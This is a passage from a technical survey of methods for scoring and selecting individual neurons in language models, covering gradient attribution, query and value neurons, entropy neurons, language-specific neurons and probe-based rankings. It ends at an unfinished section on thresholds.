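Many researchers doubt that single neurons are useful units and use features from sparse autoencoders instead. With integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues still needed somewhat more neurons than autoencoder features to reach the same faithfulness, but RelP closed the gap. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the model's activations. In these experiments, the approximation error could enter the circuit as an extra node.

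Jafari and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite result on similar sentences in Pythia-70M. About 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of that model's performance, while some 1,500 neurons were needed for half. Two likely reasons for the discrepancy are the large difference in model size and different definitions of a neuron. Jafari and colleagues followed the set-up of Marks and colleagues, and according to Arora and colleagues, earlier work of this kind treated output coordinates as neurons.

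The scoring also works without contrasting prompts. When Arora and colleagues used zero as the baseline and gave the scoring method only the original sentences, activations again formed much smaller circuits than output coordinates, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. This held under both mean and zero ablation. But the test sentences still came from the same templates, so it is still unclear how well this works on ordinary text.

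#### How far the results extend

Agreement may be an unusually easy case for gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) measures the average faithfulness, across circuit sizes, of methods that score whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. On the agreement tasks, multiplying by a single gradient did almost as well as integrated gradients, with scores of 1.10 to 1.26 against 1.10 to 1.27. On four arithmetic tasks, the single-gradient method scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20. The gap could be smaller for single neurons, which are easier to approximate with a straight line than large components are. Even so, a method that works on agreement may not work on arithmetic.

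RelP's advantage is also less certain outside this task. On a public benchmark that scores the connections between whole heads and layers, Arora and colleagues found that RelP did no better on average than attribution patching, with an error of 0.08 for each. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies agreement in Pythia-1B, finds that RelP and integrated gradients share 44 of their top 50 neurons, and that both rank all 18 neurons in its final circuit among their top 35. The choice of method can matter more lower down the list, since two of the methods the paper compares share 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

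The same paper points out that scores estimating a neuron's total effect can't be added up across layers. If an early neuron raises the output by 3 logits only because it activates a later neuron, both neurons score 3, even though the output rises by 3 in total. Blocking gradients through later feed-forward layers prevents this double counting, but then the early neuron's score is too low.

The 200 neurons of the agreement circuit also don't explain the behaviour by themselves. Only feed-forward activations were candidates for that circuit, so the attention layers stayed intact in the tests and must have carried the subject's number to the verb's position. Arora and colleagues also list circuit size as a limitation. For a single question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand because their descriptions seemed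 especially meaningful.

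## Finding neurons that act through later layers

A neuron can be necessary for a token even if its output vector doesn't directly promote that token. It may activate later neurons that do. It may change where a later attention head attends, so that the head copies information from "France" instead of "The". Or it may change the length of the final residual vector, which changes the divisor in the final normalisation. A gradient score can show that such a neuron mattered, but a single number per neuron doesn't distinguish between these effects.

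### Value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou first find the neurons that most increase the answer's log-probability. They call these **value neurons** because they contribute directly to the answer. They then look for earlier **query neurons** that help activate the value neurons.

In a plain layer, the activation of value neuron $i$ depends on the dot product $k_i \cdot x$, and $x$ contains everything that earlier neurons have added at that position. The part that comes from an earlier neuron $j$ is

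$$q_{j \to i} = a_j\,(k_i \cdot v_j)$$

This has the same form as the direct contribution score, with the value neuron's input vector in place of the token's unembedding vector.

Suppose a query neuron has an activation of 3 and the output vector $(1, 1, 0)$, and the token's unembedding vector is $(0, 0, 1)$. The query neuron's direct contribution to the token's logit is zero. A later value neuron has the input vector $(1, 0, 2)$, so the query score is $3 \times 1 = 3$. If everything else in the residual stream adds 1 to the value neuron's dot product, a ReLU gives it an activation of 4 with the query neuron and 1 without it. Let the value neuron's output vector be $(0, 1, 0.5)$, which adds 0.5 to the token's logit per unit of activation. The value neuron then contributes 2.0 with the query neuron and 0.5 without it, so the query neuron adds 1.5 to the token's logit through the value neuron.

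The inner product leaves out several things that affect the real activation.

- **The nonlinear function.** If everything else contributed −5 instead of 1, the value neuron would be inactive with or without the query neuron, which would still score 3. Yu and Ananiadou argue that the nonlinearity usually doesn't change the relative order of query neurons. That is reasonable for a single value neuron, but when we add up scores over many value neurons, it matters which of them are active.
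- **Normalisation.** The layer receives a normalised vector, so the true share includes the learned gains and a division by the scale at that layer. As with the direct contribution score, leaving out the gains can change the ranking for one value neuron, but leaving out the scale can't. The scale does matter when value neurons lie in different layers.
- **The gate.** The paper's equations give each neuron one input vector, but neurons in Llama-7B have two. The gated neuron in the first section had a gate product of 2, another product of 3 and an activation of about 5.3. Adding 1 to the gate product raises the activation to about 8.6, and adding 1 to the other product raises it to about 7.0. An inner product with only one of the two vectors misses every query neuron that acts through the other.

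The sign of a query neuron's score can also be misleading. If a gated value neuron supports the token with a negative activation, a query neuron may help by making $k_i \cdot x$ more negative, even though its score is then negative.

### Disabling 300 value neurons and 1,000 query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou also define neurons in attention layers. Each one is a column of a head's output matrix together with the number that multiplies it. For each trivia question, they zeroed the parameters of the top 300 value neurons, 200 in attention layers and 100 in feed-forward layers. The answer's probability fell by 99.2% in GPT2-large and 99.6% in Llama-7B, while disabling the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.14%. Because they disabled both kinds together, the experiment doesn't show what the feed-forward neurons do by themselves.

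The second experiment ranked feed-forward neurons by a weighted sum of their inner products with the 200 attention value neurons, counting every position in the prompt. Disabling the top 1,000 in the shallower layers, called query neurons, lowered the answer's probability by 95% on average in both models, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons. The query neurons make up about 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT2-large and 0.3% in Llama-7B.

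Random neurons are again a weak control, because an early neuron with a large activation tends to get a large inner product with many later neurons, and removing a thousand such neurons may damage the model's processing of any text. Disabling the query neurons of a different question would be more informative. Another of the paper's results is evidence against general damage, though. In Llama-7B, only one query neuron ranked in the top 300 on more than half of the questions about capitals, compared with 18 value neurons. We would expect the same query neurons to recur across questions if the ranking mostly selected neurons that are active on all text.

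The highest-scoring layers suggest that feed-forward neurons in shallow and middle layers activate attention neurons in later layers, which then activate the late feed-forward neurons that promote the answer. Most value neurons had readable vocabulary projections, but few query neurons did. This makes sense if query neurons matter because their output vectors match the input vectors of later neurons. One exception was a query neuron in layer 7 of Llama-7B, whose top tokens included "Belgium", "Ireland" and "Vienna".

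### Edge weights from gradients

Arora and colleagues measure the same kind of connection with gradients. They call a connection between two neurons an edge, and give the edge from a source neuron $s$ to a later target neuron $t$ the weight

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

They take the gradient through RelP's simplified copy of the model, so the edge weight accounts for normalisation, the nonlinearity and both input vectors of a gated neuron. In the example above, where we left out normalisation, the edge weight is 3, the same as the inner product. If the target neuron is inactive, the edge weight is 0.

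A strong edge to an unimportant neuron explains little about the output, so they also compute how much of the output measure passes along the edge. With $R_t$ for the target's own RelP score, this **attribution flow** is

$$\mathrm{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{E_{s \to t}}{a_t}\,R_t$$

In the example, the source supplies 3 of the target's 4 units of activation, and the target contributes 2.0 logits, so the flow is $\frac{3}{4} \times 2.0 = 1.5$. Dividing by the target's activation $a_t$ also gives the right sign when $a_t$ is negative.

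The gradient from source to target normally includes every route between them. Suppose neuron A adds 2 to the activation of neuron C directly and another 1 by activating neuron B, which lies between them. The edge from A to C then has a weight of 3, although 1 of that is already counted in the path through B. Arora and colleagues isolate the direct edge by stopping the gradient at every feed-forward layer between the source and the target, which reduces the weight to 2.

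Paths through attention are not blocked, so a "direct" edge can run from one position to another through several attention heads. But RelP does not count a neuron's effect on where a head attends, and neither does the inner product with attention value neurons. Ordinary gradients do include this effect, but they have the saturation problem that Kramár and colleagues found.

To test the edges, they returned to the subject-verb agreement sentences. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allow up to about 500,000 edges per sentence, and kept only the edges with the largest flows. They removed any neuron that had lost all its incoming edges or all its outgoing ones. RelP with stopped gradients passed 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, and did better than both RelP without stopped gradients and integrated gradients with ten steps. They report the 100,000 edges as 10%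 of the candidates, but by their own count it would be 20%.

This is weaker evidence for the edges than for the neurons. As the paper describes it, the procedure ablates neurons that have lost their edges and leaves the connections between the remaining neurons intact, so it mainly tests whether strongly connected neurons matter, rather than whether any particular edge does. A graph with 100,000 edges is also too large for anyone to read.

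### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a question that seems to need an intermediate step: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had found signs of these steps in a different model using learned features, and Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they could find the same signs using neurons.

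They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and began its reply with "Answer:" so that the next token would be the answer. They scored neurons with RelP against a zero baseline and kept those above a cut-off (see the section on thresholds). They also removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions, which left the 257 neurons mentioned earlier.

To interpret the neurons, the researchers used descriptions that a language model had written for each one in an earlier project by Choi and colleagues. They sorted the 23 hand-picked neurons into six groups, which match the categories in the study by Lindsey and colleagues. They then tested each group by steering, which means multiplying its neurons' activations by a fixed number. They chose one multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group.

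| Group | Neurons | Layers | What the descriptions mention | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | The word "state" in English and other languages; statehood | No |
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | The word "capital" in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | Texas | Yes |
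| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | Capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 | For one neuron, words ending in "un" | Yes |

Arora and colleagues report that the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capital of another state. This is good evidence that the model represents the state separately from the request for a capital, since a model that had memorised "Dallas, capital, Austin" would have no obvious reason to switch to another state's capital.

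Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer, even though all six neurons had passed the cut-off. The word "state" may matter little here, because "Dallas" and "capital" are probably enough to suggest Austin. Some of the other 234 neurons could also carry the same information as these six. Or steering might have lowered the probability of "Austin" without putting another token above it. A high score and a fitting description weren't enough to predict the effect of steering.

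The results for the successful groups also call for caution, because the researchers chose the neurons by their descriptions and picked the multiplier separately for each group. A multiplier of −4 can push neurons far outside their usual range. Steering other high-scoring neurons over the same range of multipliers would show how easily the answer changes in general. The descriptions are imprecise too. For example, a Dallas neuron is described as "mainly Houston".

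#### The single "say a capital" neuron

Another test avoids some of these problems by using one neuron and many questions. The highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group is neuron 8079 in layer 23, whose description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 similar questions and measured the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. For most questions, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, which for Dallas would mean "Texas" instead of "Austin".

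Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports the same kind of error from an experiment with learned features. Suppressing the features for the "capital" step on a similar Dallas prompt changed the answer to "Texas". So the two ways of dividing up a model give consistent results for this step, at least for this question.

### Neurons that change the final normalisation

Some neurons in the last layer have large output vectors that barely change any logit directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these neurons can still affect the output. Earlier researchers had named them **entropy neurons** because they mainly change the entropy of the output distribution, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the tokens.

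Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix to see which directions of the residual stream the entropy neurons write to. The decomposition splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix turns that direction into logits. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 such directions, the values drop sharply to nearly zero around direction 755, so roughly the last dozen have almost no direct effect on any logit. The entropy neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely within the space spanned by these last directions.

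Such a neuron still makes the final residual vector longer, which shrinks all the logits in about the same proportion. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens with logits 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron doubles the scale, the logits become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%.

#### Total effect with and without the scale

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing a neuron's activation with its mean and measuring the loss, which is the negative log probability of the token that actually came next. Let $r$ be the original final residual vector, $r'$ the vector after the replacement, and $\rho(r)$ the normalisation scale for $r$. If $\mathcal{L}(y)$ is the loss when the model unembeds the vector $y$, and we leave out centring and other details, the two effects are

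$$\mathrm{TE}_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{r'}{\rho(r')}\right) - \mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{r}{\rho(r)}\right)\right|, \qquad \mathrm{DE}_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{r'}{\rho(r)}\right) - \mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{r}{\rho(r)}\right)\right|$$

The total effect $\mathrm{TE}_i$ is measured with the scale recomputed after the replacement, and the direct effect $\mathrm{DE}_i$ with the scale frozen at its original value. The share of the neuron's effect that passes through the scale is then $1 - \mathrm{DE}_i/\mathrm{TE}_i$.

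"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" compared the total and direct effects of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with those of 100 random neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. The direct effect is measured with the normalization scale frozen. The two effects didn't differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed a lot for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. This supports the earlier assumption that a frozen scale is accurate enough for most single neurons, but shows that it fails for entropy neurons. The paper found similar neurons in other models, including Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

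#### How the scoring methods miss them

The direct contribution score and RelP both freeze the final normalisation scale, so they score a last-layer neuron only by the dot product of its output with the token's unembedding vector. For an entropy neuron, this is close to zero, so both methods miss its effect. Log-probability increase also misses it, because the published formula leaves out normalisation. An ordinary gradient passes through the scale, but it can badly underestimate the effect of a large change, as it did for the invented neuron in the previous section. Ablation measures the full effect if the researcher recomputes the normalisation afterwards.

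Whether this omission matters depends on the output measure. Shrinking all the logits together leaves the order of the tokens almost unchanged, so an entropy neuron does little to explain why the model chose "Paris" over "Rome". But it may be an important reason why "Paris" got a probability of 60% rather than 90%.

#### An entropy neuron on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, so that it could confidently predict the second copy by copying the first. During the second copy, they prevented neuron 2378 in the last layer from rising above its mean activation during the first copy. The entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, which means that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, this neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right, but greatly reduced it when the model was confidently wrong.

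Stolfo and colleagues also traced what activates the entropy neuron. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The researchers disabled the three strongest induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling one of them lowered the neuron's activation substantially, while disabling either of the other two alone made little difference. Disabling all three brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. If a feed-forward neuron helped to activate these heads, its effect on the output would pass through attention, the entropy neuron and the final scale. A method that freezes the scale would miss this route.

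#### Token frequency neurons

The paper also describes **token frequency neurons**, which also regulate confidence but change the logits directly. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. This moves the output towards or away from what a model would predict if it knew only how common each token is.

These neurons still show up when the scale is frozen, but their scores are easy to misread. Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. If the target is a rare token, the neuron could get a positive direct contribution score without responding to anything specific to that token. Unexpectedly, it also moves the output distribution closer to the token frequencies, because the model otherwise tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

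## Scoring neurons by correlation with inputs and behaviours

The scores described so far estimate how much each neuron contributed to one token on one prompt. Other methods start from a property that many inputs share, such as being in French. Researchers run the model on inputs with and without the property and look for neurons whose activations differ. This requires only forward passes and labels. The scores don't use the unembedding matrix or a gradient, so they can show that a neuron responds to French, but not how it affects the output.

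The property can also be something the model does, such as answering a question wrongly. The score is still a correlation. A neuron might be active before most wrong answers without causing them, because it responds to obscure names and questions about obscure people are hard.

### Mean difference and average precision

The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's mean activation on the inputs with the property, $P^+$, and its mean activation on the inputs without it, $P^-$:

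$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{x \in P^+} a_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P^-|}\sum_{x \in P^-} a_i(x)$$

For a property with more than two values, such as grammatical case, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) adds up the absolute differences between every pair of values.

The mean difference depends on a neuron's scale. A neuron whose activations range from 0 to 10 can outrank one whose activations range from 0 to 1, even if the second separates the two groups much better. A neuron with large activations may still contribute little to the residual stream, because its contribution also depends on the length of its output vector.

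Average precision avoids the problem of scale by using only the order of the activations. It treats the neuron as a classifier and its activation as the classifier's score. We sort all the inputs from highest to lowest activation, go through those with the property, and work out for each one what share of the inputs down to that point have the property. Average precision is the mean of these shares:

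$$\mathrm{AP}_i = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{x \in P^+} \frac{\text{number of inputs in } P^+ \text{ ranked at or above } x}{\text{rank of } x}$$

The score equals 1 if every input with the property ranks above every input without it. A neuron unrelated to the property scores about the fraction of inputs that have it, so 0.5 is a poor score when half the inputs have the property.

### Eight prompts and two neurons

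Suppose we want to know why a model continues "The parents" with "are", and we look for neurons that respond to plural subjects. The table gives the activations of two invented neurons at the last position of eight prompts.

| Prompt | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| The dogs | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| The cars | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| The teachers | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The parent | 0 | 1.5 |
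| The dog | 0 | 0 |
| The car | 0 | 0.5 |
| The teacher | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer can process their outputs. We hold the normalisation scale fixed at 1. Neuron A's output vector has a dot product of 0 with the unembedding vectors of both "are" and "is". Neuron B's output vector has a dot product of 0.8 with the unembedding vector of "are".

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B |
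|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy with the best single cut-off | 100% | 87.5% |
| Mean contribution to the logit of "are" on plural prompts | 0 | 2.0 |

Neuron B loses a little average precision because "The parent" (1.5) ranks above "The dogs" (1.0), so the four shares are 1, 1, 1 and 4/5. Neuron A separates the two groups perfectly and scores highest on all three correlation measures, but zeroing it would not change the logits of "are" and "is". Neuron A might raise the logits of "who" or "themselves" instead. The residual stream carries the subject's grammatical number for many purposes, and any neuron whose input vector picks up that information will correlate with it.

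A neuron in an early layer would be harder to rule out, because it could affect the output through later layers. Shilov and colleagues describe nine neurons in the first seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B that detect the plural ending "-s". When they removed these neurons, the model behaved as though the preceding word were singular. But they found the neurons with gradients and ablation, and a correlation with plural nouns wouldn't have distinguished them from neuron A.

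Correlation can also miss a neuron that matters. A neuron that is equally active on all eight prompts scores 0, even if the model can't produce a verb without it. Using a contrasting prompt as the baseline has the same problem.

Eight prompts are also far too few for a real search. If activations were random, one neuron in 70 would rank all four plural prompts above all four singular ones. Llama-7B has 352,000 feed-forward neurons, so about 5,000 of them would get a perfect score by chance.

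### Average precision for six languages

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons specific to English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese. They took 500 texts in each language and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each text. They then used average precision to score how well that average distinguished the target language from the other five.

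The method adapts earlier work by Suau and colleagues on word-level concepts. That work used a neuron's highest activation in each text, which suits a concept that appears in one word. Using the average instead favours neurons that stay active throughout the text, as one would expect of a neuron for a language.

They kept the 1,000 neurons with the lowest average precision as well as the 1,000 with the highest. One text in six is in the target language, so a neuron unrelated to that language scores about 0.17, while a neuron with lower activations on every target text than on any other text scores about 0.09. The lowest-scoring neurons are therefore as informative as the highest, but with the sign reversed, since they are least active, or most negative, on the target language.

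To test the neurons, they fixed each one at its median value on texts in the target language and had the model write 100 texts from only a start marker. The table shows how many of these texts were in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | No change (%) | Top 1,000 fixed (%) | Bottom 1,000 fixed (%) | Both fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
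| BLOOM-1b7 | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama2-7b | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

This is strong evidence for the two smaller models, since random damage is unlikely to make a model write German. In Llama2-7b, which was trained mostly on English, fixing only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons had almost no effect. That resembles neuron A on a large scale, although fixing these neurons clearly helped when the bottom 1,000 were fixed too.

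The effect also depended on the prompt. Kojima and colleagues asked Llama2-7b to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming one. Fixing the German neurons raised the share of German output on one test set from 0% to 66%, and the translations were reasonably good. When the prompt named German, fixing the French neurons produced French only 3% of the time. So fixing neurons could determine the output language when the prompt left it open, but mostly didn't override an instruction. In one exception, fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time when the prompt asked for Japanese.

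These results are less specific to feed-forward neurons than the word "neuron" suggests. Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million neurons in Llama2-7b, nearly four times the number of feed-forward neurons. Their count matches the total number of outputs from all seven weight matrices in each layer, including those in attention. If they counted this way, they treated the two factors of each gated activation as separate neurons and left out their product, which is the activation as defined here.

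### Entropy of firing rates

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed a score that covers all the languages at once. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded $p_i^k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which neuron $i$ was active. They then divided these rates by their sum and computed the entropy of the result:

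$$\mathrm{LAPE}_i = -\sum_k \hat{p}_i^{\,k} \log \hat{p}_i^{\,k}, \qquad \hat{p}_i^{\,k} = \frac{p_i^k}{\sum_{k'} p_i^{k'}}$$

The name stands for language activation probability entropy. A low value means the neuron is active mainly in a few languages. In the example above, with "plural" and "singular" in place of languages, neuron A is active on all the plural prompts and none of the singular ones, so its entropy is 0, the lowest possible. Neuron B is active on all the plural prompts and half the singular ones, so its entropy is 0.64, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two groups.

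Dividing by the sum removes differences in neurons' overall activity. Suppose one neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of two other languages, while another is active on 6% and 0.5%. Both have an entropy of 0.51, although the second fires a tenth as often. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and required an activation rate above a fixed threshold in at least one language. For LLaMA-2 70B, the threshold was 51.5%.

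A neuron can have low entropy even if it is active in more than one language. With seven languages, as in the LLaMA-2 experiments, a neuron that is equally active in two and silent in the rest has an entropy of 0.69, against a maximum of 1.95. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that such shared neurons still count as specific to each of their languages. Perhaps for this reason, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the more careful term "language-associated".

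The score also doesn't depend on the size or sign of the activation. In gated layers, Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever the output of its gate is positive, so activations of 0.001, 10 and −10 all count the same when the gate's output is positive. A neuron that is active mostly on French could either raise or lower the logits of French words.

Even so, counting how often a neuron was active worked better than averaging its activation. When Tang and colleagues computed the same entropy from mean activations, zeroing the selected neurons also disrupted other languages. Selecting every neuron active on more than 95% of a language's tokens gave no clear pattern by language. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses a similar baseline, which selects neurons active throughout every sentence of a language. It reports that many of these neurons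 overlap between languages.

#### What happened when they zeroed the neurons

Tang and colleagues zeroed each language's neurons in LLaMA-2 70B and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to general questions from 1 to 10. The table shows three of the six languages they tested this way.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
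| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The rows for other languages are a better control than the random row, because the same procedure selected those neurons. In all six languages, zeroing the language's own neurons did the most damage. But the neurons aren't fully specific to one language, since zeroing the Spanish neurons hurt French answers almost as much as zeroing the French ones did.

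The test also doesn't distinguish neurons used to read French from those used to write it. Of the roughly 23,000 neurons they selected, about 7,000 are in the second layer. Layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. The second-layer neurons probably recognise the language of the input, and without them the model may answer badly because it has misread the question. The neurons in the last few layers are more likely to explain why the model produced a particular French word.

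In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues measured the effect on the output more directly. LLaMA-2 70B often answers in English when the question is in another language. When they raised the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their average on Indonesian text, the model answered 99% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian, up from 40%. The rating of the answers also rose slightly, from 4.16 to 4.28. These neurons can therefore change the language of the output, though the experiment doesn't show which of them are responsible. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the same score to programming languages.

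### Weights of a trained probe

All these scores consider one neuron at a time. A probe considers them together. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the property from the model's activations, usually by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{property} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(b + \sum_i \theta_i a_i(x)\right)}}$$

Dalvi and colleagues (2019) ranked neurons by the absolute value of their classifier weights, $|\theta_i|$, assuming that the neurons with the most information about the property get the largest weights.

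This assumption fails when neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons have identical activations on all the training inputs, and the best prediction gives them a combined weight of 4. The weights could be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4, and the predictions would be the same. The choice between them depends on the penalty that researchers add to keep weights small. An L2 penalty sums the squared weights, so it selects 2 and 2 (a penalty of 8) over 4 and 0 (16). An L1 penalty sums their absolute values, which total 4 in every case, so the choice is arbitrary.

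When many neurons are similar, an L2 penalty spreads the weight across them, so each one looks unimportant. An L1 penalty tends to keep one and set the others' weights to zero. Researchers often prefer L1 because it returns a short list, but a neuron left off the list may be just as closely related to the property as one on it.

Sparse probing directly limits how many neurons a classifier may use. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) developed a version with a limit of $k$ neurons. They found neurons in middle layers that seemed to respond to a single feature of the context, but warned that they couldn't prove it, according to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026).

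#### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers have often judged a ranking by training a probe on the top $k$ neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They worked with multilingual BERT and grammatical properties such as tense and gender, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. (Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the hidden vector, not feed-forward activations, so the lesson carries over better than the numbers do.)

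They compared two probes, a linear one and one that assumes each neuron's values follow a normal distribution. They gave each probe neurons from several rankings, including random rankings and reversed ones that put the supposedly worst neurons first. Almost half the combinations gave the expected results. In the others, one probe often did better with random or reversed neurons than the other did with its own best neurons. On small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the other method's ranking than with its own.

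Memorisation is part of the explanation. When Antverg and Belinkov assigned random labels to words, the normal-distribution probe was better at learning those too. Its high accuracy on the real task therefore came partly from remembering each word's label, which is not evidence that it had found the right neurons.

#### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can also find information the model never uses. To test for this, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons and checked which word the model predicted. If the model used those neurons for tense, changing them should turn "makes" into "made", not "make" or "prepared".

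In one case they took the 50 neurons in layer 2 with the largest mean differences for Spanish gender. When they shifted these neurons towards the other gender, 49% of predictions were wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the same word in the other gender. When they set the same neurons to zero, only 1% of predictions were wrong, and none were the same word in the other gender. In most combinations they could zero around 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output. Finding no effect from zeroing a neuron was therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it.

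In most cases the mean-difference ranking changed the property more often, and with fewer neurons, than the two probe-based rankings, although it usually did worse on probe accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons the model actually uses. But the test favours this ranking because each shift is proportional to the neuron's mean difference, so the top-ranked neurons are the ones the experiment moves furthest. The top neuron also moves by eight times the difference between the two means, which probably takes it well outside its normal range.

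### Two recent selection procedures

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, apply the mean difference to harmful and harmless requests. They record every feed-forward activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the output matrix, so in gated layers they use the full product. They keep the 0.1% of neurons with the largest absolute mean differences across all layers, then remove any that are among the 0.1% most active on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts, because these respond to almost everything. The model's output affects which neurons are selected only through the choice of prompts.

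*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen et al., 2025) looks for neurons associated with hallucinations, defined here as confident wrong answers to trivia questions. It combines a probe with a measure of how much each neuron writes to the residual stream.

1. They sample ten answers to each question and keep 1,000 questions that the model always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong.
2. They have GPT-4o mark the tokens in each response that contain the actual answer.
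3. For every neuron and token, they divide the length of the neuron's contribution by the length of the whole layer's output, $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert / \lVert F(x) \rVert$.
4. They average this ratio over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens.
5. They train a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else, meaning the answer tokens of correct responses and the other tokens of both kinds.
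6. They keep the neurons with positive weights.

They choose the strength of the penalty by adding the classifier's accuracy on new examples to the model's performance on trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. Suppressing neurons is an intervention, so the selection doesn't depend only on correlation.

The ratio in step 3 accounts for the length of the output vector, which the mean difference ignores, but it isn't really a share of the layer's output. If two neurons contribute $(3, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, the sum is $(1, 0)$ and their ratios are 3 and 2. The ratio also discards the direction of the contribution, so it doesn't indicate which tokens a neuron raises. Its numerator is activation size times length, one of the least effective scores in Yu and Ananiadou's comparison. H-Neurons links neurons to wrong answers only through the classifier and the choice of penalty.

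Cavus and colleagues repeated the procedure with a somewhat simpler labelling scheme on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. The classifiers again predicted wrong answers better than chance, but the choice of neurons was unstable, as one would expect from the example of the two identical neurons. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma on three sets of questions, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out. When the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with L2, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed among the top-ranked ones.

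They also set nine of the selected neurons to zero in Gemma. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall could be unrelated to which neurons they chose. They describe the effect as statistically significant and say random neurons don't reproduce it, but their significance test compares zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with zeroing random ones.

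## Setting thresholds and combining scores across prompts

A score ranks the neurons but doesn't determine how many to select. Papers report that a fact depends on about four neurons, or that an answer depends on 257, but each of these numbers comes from a rule for deciding which scores are high enough to count. Researchers who use several prompts also need a way to combine each neuron's scores into one.

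### Ten scores and five rules

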